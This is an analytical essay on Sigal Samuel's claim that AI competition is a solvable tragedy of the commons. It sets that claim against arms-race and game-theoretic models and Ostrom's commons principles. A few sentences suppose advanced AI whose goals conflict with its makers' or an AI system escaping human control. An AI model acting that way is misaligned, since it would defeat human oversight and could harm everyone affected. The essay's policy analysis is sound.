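# Sigal Samuel's argument that the AI race is a solvable tragedy of the commons

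## What Samuel argued in 2023

In July 2023 the American news site Vox published Sigal Samuel's short article *AI is a "tragedy of the commons." We've got solutions for that*. Samuel argued that competition between the companies building advanced artificial intelligence is a tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more while the harm falls on everyone. She rejected the term executives and politicians often use for it, an arms race, in which each side does best by going faster whatever the other does. She found the commons comparison encouraging because the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, had documented many communities that kept their pastures, forests and irrigation canals from ruin. Samuel thought AI governance could borrow from them.

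Samuel is a senior reporter for Future Perfect, Vox's section on large global problems. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose co-founders she cites in the article, lists it on its *In the Press* page under 6 July 2023, with a reading time of three minutes. Samuel covers several steps of her argument in a sentence or two each, though a longer essay would have to defend them.

### The pause debate and Samuel's March article

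By July, the question of whether to slow AI down had been in the news for months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Baidu were rushing to release their own chatbots. Also in March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quoted the letter's claim that developers were "locked in an out-of-control race".

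Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* described an obvious weakness of a voluntary pause. A company that paused would fall behind its rivals, who would later benefit from any safety work the pause had made possible. Economists use the term "free riding" for benefiting from others' restraint or effort without doing one's share. People were already treating AI competition as a collective action problem before Samuel called it a commons.

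Samuel had joined the debate on 20 March with *The case for slowing down AI* (2023), a much longer Vox piece built around three objections to going slower. One objection is that technological progress is inevitable. She replies that societies have held back other technologies, including human cloning, and argues that progress feels inevitable because of strong incentives, which people can change. Another objection is that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make such systems safe. She and the researchers she interviews reply that existing models already offer plenty to study.

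The remaining objection is that the United States would lose an arms race with China, and Samuel's answer contains much of what she would write in July. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told her that talk of a race wrongly implies that all that matters is who finishes slightly ahead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, suggested that the Chinese government might go more slowly than the American one because it wants technology it can control. Samuel also reports the opposite view from a senior Microsoft executive, who told her he did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had.

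The March article closes with a scenario from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She imagined that AI able to automate the work behind science and economic growth was twenty years off, and compared three ways of getting there: a spike in the next two years, an eighteen-year pause followed by a two-year spike, and gradual improvement over the whole period. She preferred gradual improvement. Computing power would keep growing during a pause, so progress might be even faster once it ended. Samuel's article likens the gradual route to flattening the curve of Covid-19 infections, a passage excerpted in HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023). The danger is a surge that overwhelms "society's capacity to adapt", as a surge of patients overwhelms hospitals. The March article treated this capacity as a limit, but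 by July Samuel was treating it as a commons, a shared resource that companies use up.

### Three objections to the arms-race picture

Samuel begins the July article with the argument she sets out to refute, that if we do not build advanced AI, somebody more reckless will, so we should be the ones to build it. She makes three objections, all of which had appeared in some form in the March piece.

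Samuel argues that AI has no single finish line. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with many uses and many makers, whereas the atomic bomb was one device with one purpose. This is an argument against calling AI development a sprint, but a weaker one against calling it an arms race in the strict sense, since Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before 1914 without a finish line.

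She next argues that if one laboratory takes the time to solve a safety problem, others may adopt the solution, which leaves everyone better off. The Clemson article drew a gloomier lesson from the same spillover, because a laboratory has less reason to do safety work if its rivals can benefit without doing it. The two readings are compatible, since spillover makes a company's caution more valuable to the world but not to the company. Commons and free-rider problems share this gap between private and collective benefit.

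The last objection comes from Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI. In her Time essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), she argued that the winner may be advanced AI itself, if its goals conflict with ours, and that rushing can then be the losing move. This is a strong reason to doubt the arms-race picture, but it does not show that the AI race is a tragedy of the commons, because the users of a commons do gain, at least for a while, by taking more.

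### Hardin's pasture and Samuel's commons

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 essay in *Science*. He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. War, poaching and disease may keep the herds smaller than the land can support for centuries. Once those checks weaken, each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal.

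Some invented figures show why the answer leads to ruin. Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture that already feeds as many cattle as it can. One more cow is worth $100 to its owner, but it eats grass the other animals needed, causing $150 of damage that all ten men share equally, at $15 each. The owner gains $85, while the group as a whole loses $50. If all ten add a cow, each gains $100 and loses $150, so he ends up $50 worse off than if nobody had added one. Yet a man who abstains while the other nine add a cow loses $135. Whatever the others do, he is $85 better off adding a cow than abstaining, and the same arithmetic applies to the next cow.

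A pasture like this is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to exclude users and each user's consumption leaves less for the others. Fisheries and groundwater basins are standard examples. Samuel's example is the atmosphere, or more exactly its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without climate disaster. Any one company can argue that cutting its emissions is pointless, but when many companies act on that argument, their combined emissions harm the whole planet. Hardin himself had applied the idea to the atmosphere in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), describing it as a "common sink" for waste.

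In Samuel's account of AI, the commons is "society's capacity to absorb the impacts of AI without tipping into disaster", or absorptive capacity for short. Companies draw on it whenever they deploy more advanced systems or deploy them faster. She does not say which impacts count, how to measure the remaining capacity, or where the tipping point lies, whereas climate scientists can express the equivalent limit in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

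The excuse she attributes to companies also differs a little from the herdsman's reasoning. The excuse is that if OpenAI does not deploy a system, Google or Baidu will. In the pasture example, a herdsman who holds back spares the group $150 of damage, but only $15 of that saving is his own. A company that expects a rival to use up whatever capacity it leaves is making the stronger claim that its restraint would prevent no damage at all. If that were true, even a company that cared equally about everyone's losses would see no point in stopping alone.

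### Ostrom's answer to Hardin

Hardin's pasture has no rules. Economists call this open access, meaning that nobody enforces limits on who may use the resource or how much they may take. A governed commons may have the same grass and cattle, but its users have agreed who may graze, how many animals each may bring and what happens to those who bring more. The 1968 essay did not distinguish between the two. Thirty years later, Hardin conceded that his weightiest mistake was omitting the word "unmanaged", and that he had analysed only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails.

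Samuel says that Hardin saw only two solutions, total government control or total privatisation. Michelle Nijhuis summarises him the same way in her Aeon essay *The miracle of the commons*. The summary is fair to his conclusions about ownership, and in 1998 he still described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise. But it leaves out his other proposal, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which reasonably describes a village that fines its own members for overgrazing.

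Ostrom studied villages of that kind in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Her cases include the high meadows of Törbel in Switzerland, three Japanese villages with common land, the irrigation communities of Valencia, Murcia and Alicante in Spain, and the zanjeras, associations of irrigating farmers in the Philippines. In each case, users had long managed a common-pool resource under rules they had largely made themselves. *Tragedy Revisited*, Science's retrospective on Hardin's essay fifty years later, named Ostrom's work first among the research that had challenged him. Samuel's optimism is based on her finding that people can, and sometimes do, prevent a tragedy of the commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on collective ownership of AI, uses the same distinction between open access and a governed commons to treat AI as a problem of institutional design.

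Ostrom drew eight design principles from her cases, features that long-lasting institutions for governing common-pool resources tend to share. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that these features are usually missing where a commons has failed. Samuel turns these after-the-fact observations into instructions. Her wording is also less detailed than Ostrom's, which appears more fully in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table based on Ostrom's 1990 book.

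| Principle | Ostrom's formulation, condensed | Samuel's paraphrase, condensed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clearly defined boundaries | Clear limits both to the resource and to the group with rights to harvest it | Define the community that manages the resource |
| 2. Proportional equivalence between benefits and costs | Each user's allowance fits local conditions and the labour, materials or money that the rules require | Balance use of the resource against its maintenance |
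| 3. Collective-choice arrangements | Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them | Involve everyone affected in writing the rules |
| 4. Monitoring | Monitors check both the resource and its users, and are users themselves or partly accountable to them | Monitor the resource and how people use it |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Rule-breakers are likely to face penalties that fit the seriousness and context of the offence, from other users or officials accountable to them | Create escalating sanctions for rule-breakers |
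| 6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms | Users and officials can turn quickly to cheap, local places to settle disputes | Establish a procedure for resolving conflicts |
| 7. Minimal recognition of rights to organise | Outside governments do not challenge the users' own institutions, and users have long-term rights to the resource | Get the authorities to recognise the community's right to organise and set rules |
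| 8. Nested enterprises | Where the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work of governing it | Encourage governance structures at several scales |

Samuel's version differs most from Ostrom's in the second principle. Colwell reproduces the original heading from the 1990 book, "Congruence between appropriation and provision rules and local conditions", where appropriation means taking from the resource and provision means maintaining it. On an irrigation canal, a farmer who gets twice the water might have to dig for twice as many days, and a canal in a dry valley would need different rules from one in a wet valley. Samuel's version requires only that total use and total upkeep balance. A village that kept its canal in perfect repair by making its poorest farmers do all the digging would satisfy her version but not Ostrom's. Life Itself's *Elinor Ostrom's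 8 Principles for Managing a Commons*, another popular summary, keeps the reference to local needs and conditions, so a short summary doesn't have to omit it.

Applied to AI, Samuel's version concerns whether companies are deploying systems faster than society can adjust. Ostrom's would also cover whether the companies that use up most of society's capacity to adjust bear a matching share of the burden.

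Samuel's version of Ostrom's principles also has smaller omissions that matter. Her first principle defines the community but leaves out the boundary of the resource, which is harder to define when the resource is a society's capacity to cope. Her fourth leaves out the monitors' accountability to the users, and her fifth does not say who imposes the penalties. In Ostrom's version, the users or officials who answer to them do much of the monitoring and penalizing.

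### Three proposals and a different story

Samuel then observes that people were already pressing for some of these principles in AI without knowing it, and she gives three examples.

Avital Balwit, writing in the magazine Asterisk, had proposed tracking the location of advanced AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train their largest models, and requiring anyone who uses many of them to prove that the resulting models meet safety and security standards. Samuel matches this to the fourth principle, monitoring, but it covers only half of that principle. Chip tracking would show who is training large models. Ostrom's monitors also check the state of the resource, and chip tracking would not show how much disruption a society can still absorb.

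Samuel matches the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, with legal liability for companies whose systems cause harm. She draws on Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, who had argued that liability is one of the few threats these companies take seriously. Liability is a sanction, but whether it is graduated depends on how a court or legislature designs it. Graduated sanctions start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, while a first lawsuit over a serious harm could be ruinous.

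For the eighth principle, Samuel points to international coordination of the kind states achieved on nuclear non-proliferation. Such an agreement would be the top layer of a nested system, but Ostrom's principle also requires the layers beneath it.

Five of Ostrom's principles have no match: boundaries, the fit between benefits and costs, participation in rule-making, conflict resolution and the right to organise. Samuel acknowledges that "we're not applying all her principles yet" and gives this as one reason to make the link to Ostrom explicit. She does not say what the missing five would require. Two of them settle who belongs to the community and who writes its rules, and until those questions are answered it is hard to say whom chip monitors should answer to.

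Her other reason is that the arms-race narrative discourages people from acting. AI companies, she writes, love it because it justifies their rush to market, but it leaves everyone else pessimistic. Describing the tragedy as only potential reminds people that they can avert it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published later, supports her suspicion that the arms-race narrative serves AI companies. It traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and argues that the narrative has since crowded out useful policy and damaged international cooperation.

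Samuel offers no evidence that a commons story would make people more hopeful, and the phrase's history gives some reason to doubt it. Hardin wrote that the logic of the commons "remorselessly generates tragedy", so a reader who knows the phrase only from him could be as fatalistic as someone who sees AI as an arms race. The hope in Samuel's version comes from Ostrom's cases, so it depends on how closely the AI market resembles a Swiss meadow or a Philippine canal.

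## Is AI competition a commons, an arms race or something else?

Whether AI companies can learn from Swiss herdsmen depends partly on what a company gains by going faster and who suffers the harm. People were disputing both points when Samuel wrote.

### The case for winning

A month before her article, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". He expected China's government to spread its AI abroad through 5G networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could, and he closed with the words "We win, they lose", as Fortune (2023) reported.

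American officials now say much the same. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors who reject the idea, quote several of them in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ from its makers'. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied, "whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang (2026) in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

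Hegseth's comparison is the most useful of these statements because he admits that haste is risky, though he thinks coming second is riskier. This justifies racing only if a lead would turn into lasting power and China would be unwilling to slow down even if the United States did. If both are true, going faster is best whatever the other side does.

Game theorists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma if both sides would still be better off if they both held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with nuclear weapons. Each side loses 1 by building them, but a side that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. Building therefore leaves a side 1 better off whether or not its rival builds, so both build and end up at −1, when they could have stayed at 0. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) models the case for racing in this way, then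 rejects that case, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The research institute RAND applies the game to the United States and China in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and sees room for cooperation if the two governments judge rushing more dangerous than coming second.

Hardin's herdsmen also face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by adding a cow whatever the others do, so Samuel's two labels are less opposed than she suggests. They differ in where the gain comes from. A state in an arms race gains at its rival's expense, while a herdsman gains grass and damages a pasture that he also uses. An AI company could be gaining at its rivals' expense while also damaging something it shares with them.

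### Why going fast might not pay

Grace thinks the case for racing goes wrong at an earlier step. In her TIME essay, she compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice, he can probably sprint more carefully than Bob, who might try it. He has a selfish reason to walk, since he falls in with everybody else if the ice breaks, but he runs because he expects Bob to run.

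Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that AI companies can behave as if they are in a race even if their incentives are not those of a race. An event where all the prizes are for checkers would not be a chess tournament, even if chess champions played furiously there. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse. She argues that the distinction matters because people use the race to excuse imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination, and both excuses require the incentives to be those of a race.

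Her argument depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether that danger affects the person deciding whether to race. If the rewards were certain and the danger absent, racing would be the right choice. Grace also accepts that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a good deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, even if most people do not. An executive who thinks catastrophe unlikely, and expects to be very rich before it could happen, might find racing sensible.

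Arbel and Tokson instead question what the winner would gain. Like Samuel, they see no finish line, and they add that knowledge about AI spreads so easily that a leader who speeds up often helps rivals speed up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA argues that dozens of private firms competing for revenue and market share do not much resemble two states stockpiling weapons.

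Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They also concede that AI able to improve itself might make a short lead durable, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to get in the way. The general rule that leads are short-lived might therefore not hold for AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, said that both it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

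### Local harms and shared safety

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that comparisons with weapons fit civilian AI. They set military uses aside and compare AI accidents with accidents at nuclear power stations. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race to build reactors. An unsafe reactor harms the people nearby, and in many countries the public turned against the technology. If a faulty diagnostic tool injures patients in France, the French government likewise has its own reasons to regulate it, whatever China does.

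On this view, there is less need for a global agreement because governments already have both the motive and the power to act. The argument applies better to harms that fall mostly within the country using the AI, such as those from a biased hiring tool, than to harms that would cross borders, such as those from a self-spreading computer worm or an AI system that had escaped human control.

Tim Juvshik, the philosopher who wrote the Clemson News article on free riding, compares AI harms that cross borders to greenhouse gases. If the United States alone regulated AI, he argues, China and Japan could free ride on its caution. He therefore wants enforceable rules, including heavy fines and the power to shut down experiments. He also calls AI a public good, like a subway. Economists use the term more narrowly, for goods that are hard to keep anyone from using and that one person's use does not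 diminish. Published safety research fits that definition, but a subscription chatbot does not, because its provider can exclude people who don't pay.

The remedy depends on whether the problem is people taking too much from a commons, which calls for limits, or contributing too little to a public good, which calls for funding. Generous government funding for safety research would ease the shortage of safety work, but companies could still release their products faster than society could adjust.

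### Can companies use up society's capacity to cope?

It is hard to exclude users from a common-pool resource, and this is about as true of absorptive capacity as it is of a fishery. A company can usually launch a chatbot without permission, though governments could require a licence, as they do for fishing boats.

The other condition, that one user's consumption leaves less for the rest, is harder to meet. Some of society's capacity runs down with use. A regulator who spends a month examining one product has a month less for the next. It also recovers with time, as grass does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But unlike overgrazing, which only makes a pasture worse,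 exposure to AI can also build capacity. A bank that has dealt with one wave of AI-written fraud may cope better with the next.

The worst harms from AI do not necessarily depend on total use. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable system has outpaced safety measures. A second company that merely catches up with the leader therefore adds no danger, whereas each cow added to a shared pasture eats as much as the first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan instead assumes that each laboratory's research adds to a common hazard.

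Samuel's commons metaphor is reasonable for diffuse harms that grow with the amount of AI in use, such as fraud or large volumes of synthetic text, but it poorly describes one very capable system escaping control.

The commons metaphor also fits poorly with Grace's doubt that rushing is worthwhile at all, because the two call for different remedies. A herdsman who understands Hardin's argument will still add a cow because he gains from it, so the village needs enforced limits. A man on thin ice will walk rather than run if he has good information about the ice and some assurance that the others will walk too.

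### A model with a threshold

Both situations can arise in a model that two philosophers published before Samuel wrote. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) studies when voluntary ethics guidelines for AI would work. At least 84 sets of them existed at the time. In the model, each member of a group starts with an endowment *b*, and members who show restraint give up a fraction *c* of it. If enough members show restraint to reach a threshold, nobody loses anything more. Otherwise, with probability *r*, everyone loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. On average, a restrained member ends up with *b*(1 − *c*) if the group reaches the threshold and *b*(1 − *rm* − *c*) if it does not. An unrestrained member ends up with *cb* more in either case.

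Suppose five firms each have an endowment of 1, and restraint costs 0.1. The table shows one firm's payoff from restraint first, then its payoff from racing. The expected loss is *rm*.

| Firms needed | Expected loss | Too few others show restraint | This firm's choice decides | Enough others show restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.9 or 1.0 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.7 or 0.8 | 0.9 or 0.8 | 0.9 or 1.0 |
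| Three | 0.05 | 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.9 or 0.95 | 0.9 or 1.0 |
| All five | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.5 | Cannot happen |

In the top row, a firm whose choice decides the outcome gets 0.9 if it shows restraint and 0.5 if it doesn't. A firm's restraint is wasted if too few others join in or if enough already have. The group can therefore settle with either no firms showing restraint or exactly three doing so while the other two free-ride. A firm does better on average by showing restraint if each rival independently has between about a 24% and a 76% chance of doing the same. The effort will probably fail anyway if that chance is lower, and the others will probably manage alone if it is higher.

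If the group needs all five firms to show restraint, none of them can free-ride. Each does best by showing restraint if all the others do, and by racing if even one does not. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each is tempted to leave and chase a hare. Grace's crowd on the ice is in much the same position.

With an expected loss of 0.05, a firm always does better by racing. LaCroix and Mohseni call such cases a prisoner's dilemma, but with these figures there is no dilemma, since each firm gets 0.95 if all five race and only 0.9 if all five show restraint. With an expected loss of 0.2, each firm gets 0.9 if all show restraint and 0.8 if all race. Yet if a firm's rivals choose independently, each with the same probability of restraint, its chance of being the decisive third firm to show restraint is at most 37.5%. Restraint then saves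 it at most 0.075 on average, less than the 0.1 it gives up. Firms that cannot coordinate will therefore race, though all would prefer that none did.

LaCroix and Mohseni then simulate a population of 100, divided into groups, whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. Restraint spreads more easily when it requires little sacrifice, when people perceive the danger as large, and when groups are small. Group size matters because one member's choice is more likely to be decisive in a small group. That chance can reach 50% in a group of three that needs two members to show restraint, but never exceeds about 18% in a group of 21 that needs 11.

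This is encouraging for Samuel, since there are only a few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models). LaCroix and Mohseni go further and recommend many separate agreements within single laboratories or professional bodies. That advice suits their model, in which a group that fails harms only itself. It would not help much against a disaster that one careless laboratory could cause for everyone.

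They also assume that people who promise restraint keep their promise, and they leave out rewards and punishments, so the model cannot show what Ostrom's monitors and graduated sanctions would add. The model has no prize for coming first either, which is what Andreessen and Hegseth care about most.

### What a prize changes

The following extension, which is not LaCroix and Mohseni's, adds a prize for racing. Suppose that racing brings the deciding firm in the top row of the table an extra 0.5. If the prize survives a disaster, the firm gets 1.0 by racing and 0.9 by restraint, so it races. If a disaster would destroy the prize too, the expected loss halves the whole 1.5, leaving 0.75, so the firm holds back. Even then, it would race for a prize above 0.8. Hegseth and Grace can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about racing, because they differ on what the winner would have left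 after a disaster.

Gan's model combines a contest for a prize with a shared danger. Three laboratories compete for commercial leadership during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research spending, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference between these outcomes to the contest, averaging two methods of calculation, and the rest to the commons problem, in which each laboratory ignores the risk it imposes on the others. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the contest's share is 44%.

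The figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he assumes how fast the laboratories race, then works out how strong the contest must be to explain that speed. Still, neither force alone is enough to produce racing that fast, so Samuel and her opponents may each be partly right. Gan also finds some support for Arbel and Tokson. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule, though real leaks are slower and less complete.

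In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, it is not stable for both to race forever, because even a leader gains by slowing down for a while. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. In one example from that middle range, a leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow if it races, and 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep it from slowing down first.

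No government has to enforce restraint in this model, because each firm can threaten to race if the other does. The threat works only if cheating is discovered quickly, so restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its best system before deploying it. Ostrom's fourth principle, monitoring, would therefore matter even if Grace is right that restraint can be in a company's own interest.

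Another difficulty is that rivals may be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one, each of which either pauses or races towards superintelligence at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear losing more, especially when they are nearly level. Under some other conditions, both would pause if they trusted each other, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people behaved somewhat like that laggard, choosing the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

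Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic and considers AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons. One of his conditions for a tragedy is that each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, and Grace disputes that this condition holds. His main evidence is that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But those states are at war, so falling behind is about as dangerous for them as it can be.

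### Telling the games apart

Support for a slowdown within the AI companies in 2026 fits a stag hunt, in which each player is willing to cooperate if the others do, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Superville and Tang reported that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. People in a prisoner's dilemma would also support a rule that binds everyone, themselves included, because they would do better under it than in a free-for-all.

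If its rivals had slowed down, a company in a stag hunt would slow down too, even with no penalty for cheating, while a company in a prisoner's dilemma would speed up. Voluntary pauses are therefore worth studying. According to Axios, Altman said that a security breach at another company had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Its competitors' behavior during such a pause would be better evidence of which game they are in than anything they have signed.

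If rivals keep matching new capabilities within months, as DeepSeek did after o1, a lead in AI is worth less than Andreessen supposes. It would be strong evidence for his view if a company stayed ahead for years with the help of self-improving AI.

To judge whether absorptive capacity is a commons, researchers would need to find out whether harm rises with the total amount of AI in use or with the capability of the best system. If fraud losses grow each time another company releases a cheap copy of an older model, the companies are depleting a shared resource. If serious incidents come only with new frontier models, a limit on total deployment would not address most of the danger.

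## Does the evidence from pastures and fisheries apply to AI?

Even if society's capacity to absorb AI is a commons, the rules that worked for Swiss meadows might not protect it. Ostrom's principles have a good record on the natural resources she studied, but it is much less certain that they carry over to a fast-moving global technology. Ostrom warned that it is difficult to move from local commons to global ones.

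### The record on land and water

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, scored 91 studies relevant to the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". The nine mainly theoretical studies averaged 2.33, while the other 82, which drew on evidence from forests, fisheries, pastures and canals, averaged about 3.9.

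The same researchers coded 77 individual cases, noting which principles each community followed and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. A case counted in a principle's favour if the community followed the principle and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The link with success was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except the eighth, nested governance, which Samuel matches to international coordination. For that principle, the link was significant only at the 10% level.

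In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio, Barnett and colleagues recoded 69 of these cases using a stricter test. They classed a community as a failure if its members were in serious conflict, even if the resource was healthy. They counted eleven principles rather than eight, because Cox and colleagues had split three of Ostrom's in two. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven and unsuccessful ones 4.3, but no single principle was enough for success. Samuel found that AI proposals match three of Ostrom's eight principles, and these results give little reason to expect three to achieve much without the rest.

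Samuel leaves out both parts of Ostrom's second principle, local fit and proportionality, when paraphrasing it. Both were common in the successful cases and rare in the failures, whether the resource was water, fish or timber.

Some of the most concrete evidence comes from *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999), which compares 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. It compares their crop intensity, which is 100% if all the land is in full use for one season and 300% if it is in full use for three. Near the head of the canals, the farmers' systems reached 246% and the government's 208%. At the tail, where farmers get whatever water the others have left, the figures were 237% and 182%.

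The government systems had better equipment, made of concrete and steel, while the farmers used mud, stone and trees. One government system, Chiregad, replaced five farmer-owned systems and never supplied water consistently to more than two of the villages. Its designers had studied the engineering but ignored the farmers' rules.

A satellite image of the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet shows a similar pattern. About a tenth of the pasture was degraded in Mongolia, which had let herders keep their traditional group ownership and seasonal movements. About three-quarters was degraded in the Russian part, where the state had settled herders on collective farms, and more than a third in the Chinese part, which had moved from collectives to private plots. State control and private ownership were the two remedies Hardin recommended.

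### What case studies cannot show

Families who trust one another will find it easier to agree on fines and to leave some grass for their neighbours. A researcher would then find good rules and good pasture together even if the rules had done little. The Nepal comparison reduces this problem because the analysis behind it allowed for the size of each irrigation system, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water. But governments don't place canals at random, and they may build where farmers were already struggling.

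The records are also patchy. Baggio and colleagues had complete information for only 27 of their 69 cases. In 13 of the 20 fisheries, they could not tell whether the monitors answered to anyone.

So there is good evidence that groups with the principles succeed more often than groups without them. There is less evidence that a group without the principles would succeed if it adopted them, as Samuel hopes AI developers and governments will.

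### Ostrom's doubts about global commons

Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons why global commons are harder to govern than local ones:

- More people have to agree, and someone has to enforce the rules on all of them.
- Cultural differences, and the gap between rich and poor countries, make it harder to find shared interests.
- Global resources affect one another in complicated ways, as climate and biodiversity do.
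- Change is accelerating, so past lessons apply less and less.
- Treaties bind only the states that accept them, which lets a government hold out for special privileges.
- There is only one globe. People who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere.

They wrote that these problems "clearly erode the confidence" with which anyone can build on local successes, but they still thought the local cases were a useful place to start. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more hopeful. It argues that the logic is much the same at both scales, so the principles of cooperation should be similar too.

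The number of participants may be the least serious of the six problems for AI, because there are few frontier developers. Accelerating change is a bigger problem. Villagers could adjust their grazing rules over generations while the meadow stayed much the same, but a rule written for this year's AI models may not suit next year's. The need for consent is also a serious problem, because a single country that stayed out of an agreement could host the laboratory that caused a disaster.

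The 1999 article contains another warning, from the north Pacific halibut fishery. Catch limits protected the fish there for decades, but anyone could join in. Crews competed to catch as much as possible before the others did, which wasted money, endangered the crews and lowered the quality of the fish. The fishery later gave individual operators tradable quotas. A limit on the total amount of AI that companies may deploy could cause a similar race, because every company would have a reason to hurry unless each had its own share.

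### Stern's six features, applied to AI

In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asked whether Ostrom's principles would work for global resources and for the risks of emerging technologies. He began with six features that the local commons in her research tend to share and global commons lack. The last column of the table extends his comparison to AI.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons | AI competition |
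|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A forest or watershed | The planet | Mostly global, since software crosses borders easily |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | A few frontier developers, but many more companies that deploy AI |
| Awareness | People use the resource on purpose and live off it | Damage is a by-product of other activities | Disruption is a by-product, though executives discuss it openly |
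| Interests | Those who overuse the resource bear most of the cost | Much of the cost falls on other places and generations | Developers take the profits, and many harms fall on outsiders |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied | Fairly similar among American developers, less so between them and Chinese ones |
| Learning from experience | The resource recovers within a generation and behaves fairly predictably | Recovery is slow or impossible, and the system keeps changing | Possible with small harms, perhaps not with a catastrophe |

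The small number of frontier developers is the strongest point in Samuel's favor. Their chief executives could meet in one room, and small groups also did better in LaCroix and Mohseni's model.

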